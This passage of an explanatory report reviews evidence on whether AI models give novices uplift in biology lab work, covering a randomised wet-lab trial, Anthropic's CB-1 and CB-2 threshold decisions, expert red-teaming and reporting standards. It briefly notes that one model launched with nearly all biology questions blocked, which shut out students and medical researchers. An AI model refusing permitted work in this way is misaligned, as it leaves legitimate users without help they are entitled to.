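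The low completion rates also led Hong and colleagues to combine the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The model bases each task's estimate partly on the others and allows for differences in people's skill. They estimate that, for a typical task of this kind, AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. This analysis wasn't part of the original plan, and it generalises from only five tasks. Still, a modest benefit seems to me more likely than none, and the result makes a very large benefit unlikely for these models and these people.

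### Other models, other people and more practice

Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models as the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the much larger benefit from AI on the written tests can't be due to newer models. The most likely reason for the difference is that the laboratory trial required hands-on work. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

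The result may not hold for later models. In molecular cloning, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner, but wasn't noticeably quicker to ask for the right ones. This matches the UK institute's finding about plasmids. Better models or specialised biology tools could remove this weakness, and Hong and colleagues point to a newer biology system that makes fewer such errors. Improvements in written advice might help less with tasks that depend on manual skill.

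Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model. The proposal works only if a company can still strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark.

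More practice with AI could also change the result. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of an experiment might have helped a model work out what went wrong. People who used AI more didn't do significantly better at cell culture, but the estimate is again too uncertain to show that use made no difference. A longer trial could make AI look more or less helpful, since the internet group might catch up in cell culture while more of the AI group might finish the harder tasks.

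The trial may overstate AI's usefulness to a real attacker in some ways, because participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and they completed separate tasks without having to combine them into one project. It may understate that usefulness in other ways, because an attacker could study at home, spend a year on the work or ask a knowledgeable friend.

The few earlier laboratory studies were much smaller or shorter. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to insert a gene into bacteria. Those with AI seemed to do somewhat better, but the difference wasn't significant.

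People with more training may gain more. In a 2024 OpenAI trial, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about biological threats with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the biologists' answers were 0.88 points more accurate with GPT-4 and the students' were 0.25 points more accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic ran uplift trials on virology protocols and catastrophic scenarios before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In its tests with 33 PhD-level biologists, the average score was 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference, but even the best plans weren't fully workable.

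*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that expert uplift matters more than novice uplift and will come first. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a project from 1% to 2.6%, and an expert's from 40% to 60%. The novice's chance grows more in proportion, but by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 20 for the expert. But there are far more novices than experts, so even a small gain could matter if enough novices tried. No trial has yet measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory, and according to METR's post, such trials will probably be much harder to run.

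### From evidence to a threshold decision

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. The laboratory trial is more relevant to CB-1, because its participants were novices following established methods.

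Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, including Claude Opus 5 and, since September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5. This is consistent with the trial, because those models are newer than the ones it tested and the threshold is about whether a model could help, which doesn't require the average novice to finish a project in eight weeks. Anthropic also added safeguards to Opus 4 in 2025 because it couldn't rule out the risk, and a trial with an interval as wide as 0.24 to 2.62 can't rule it out either.

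This caution has drawbacks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use the model for other work. This block also stops students and medical researchers from getting answers. METR's post recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, partly because using them early gives companies time to reduce mistaken refusals.

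The CB-2 decisions have been harder. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 didn't reach the threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's earlier definition of the threshold focused on models that help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could greatly help an expert team without replacing the world's best specialist. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 seems closer to the old definition than the new one.

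Anthropic again decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In an outside review of the public evidence, MCNAIR found that the CB-2 decision depended mostly on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model and judge what it gives them. The model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and knowing how far to trust its own technical advice. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

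This evidence bears more directly on the threshold than a multiple-choice score does. But it depends on who the experts are and how well they use the model, and the laboratory trial shows how much that skill varies. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* takes a simpler approach to part of the question, assuming that Mythos 5.1 is at least as capable of harm as Mythos 5 and so automatically counts as CB-1. This comparison is useful for applying an earlier warning to a newer model, but it can't show whether that model has crossed the next threshold.

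In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that tests like these would catch a step change in advance. His doubt seems reasonable, because if a model stays below the threshold mainly due to poor judgement, one large improvement in judgement could push its successor past it, and steadily rising benchmark scores might give little warning. A laboratory trial would provide better evidence, but it takes months to organise, and companies usually have only days or weeks before a release.

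A trial result also has to be converted into a level of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak with a scenario in which a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That is still a very serious increase, but they didn't expect risk to rise in proportion to novices' success in the laboratory.

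### What outsiders need to judge the evidence

Outsiders can judge whether a score applies elsewhere only if the developer publishes how it got the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. Developers who follow it explain what a test measures, how they ran and graded it, how people performed on it and how the results led to their conclusions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three developers' reports from spring 2025, which predate it.

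Details of this kind would change how a reader interprets the scores in this section. A VCT score of 28% looks poor to a reader who doesn't know that experts scored 22% under the same strict marking. Outscoring the experts is less impressive given that they had at most half an hour for each question.

The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks. For the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues followed CONSORT, an established standard for reporting randomised trials, and published their analysis code. Neither standard covers red-teaming, the main basis for the Mythos 5.1 decision. To judge the red-teaming, outsiders would need to know at least who the experts were, how long they worked with the model, how often they disagreed and what would have counted as crossing the threshold. A developer could publish all of this without revealing dangerous biological information.
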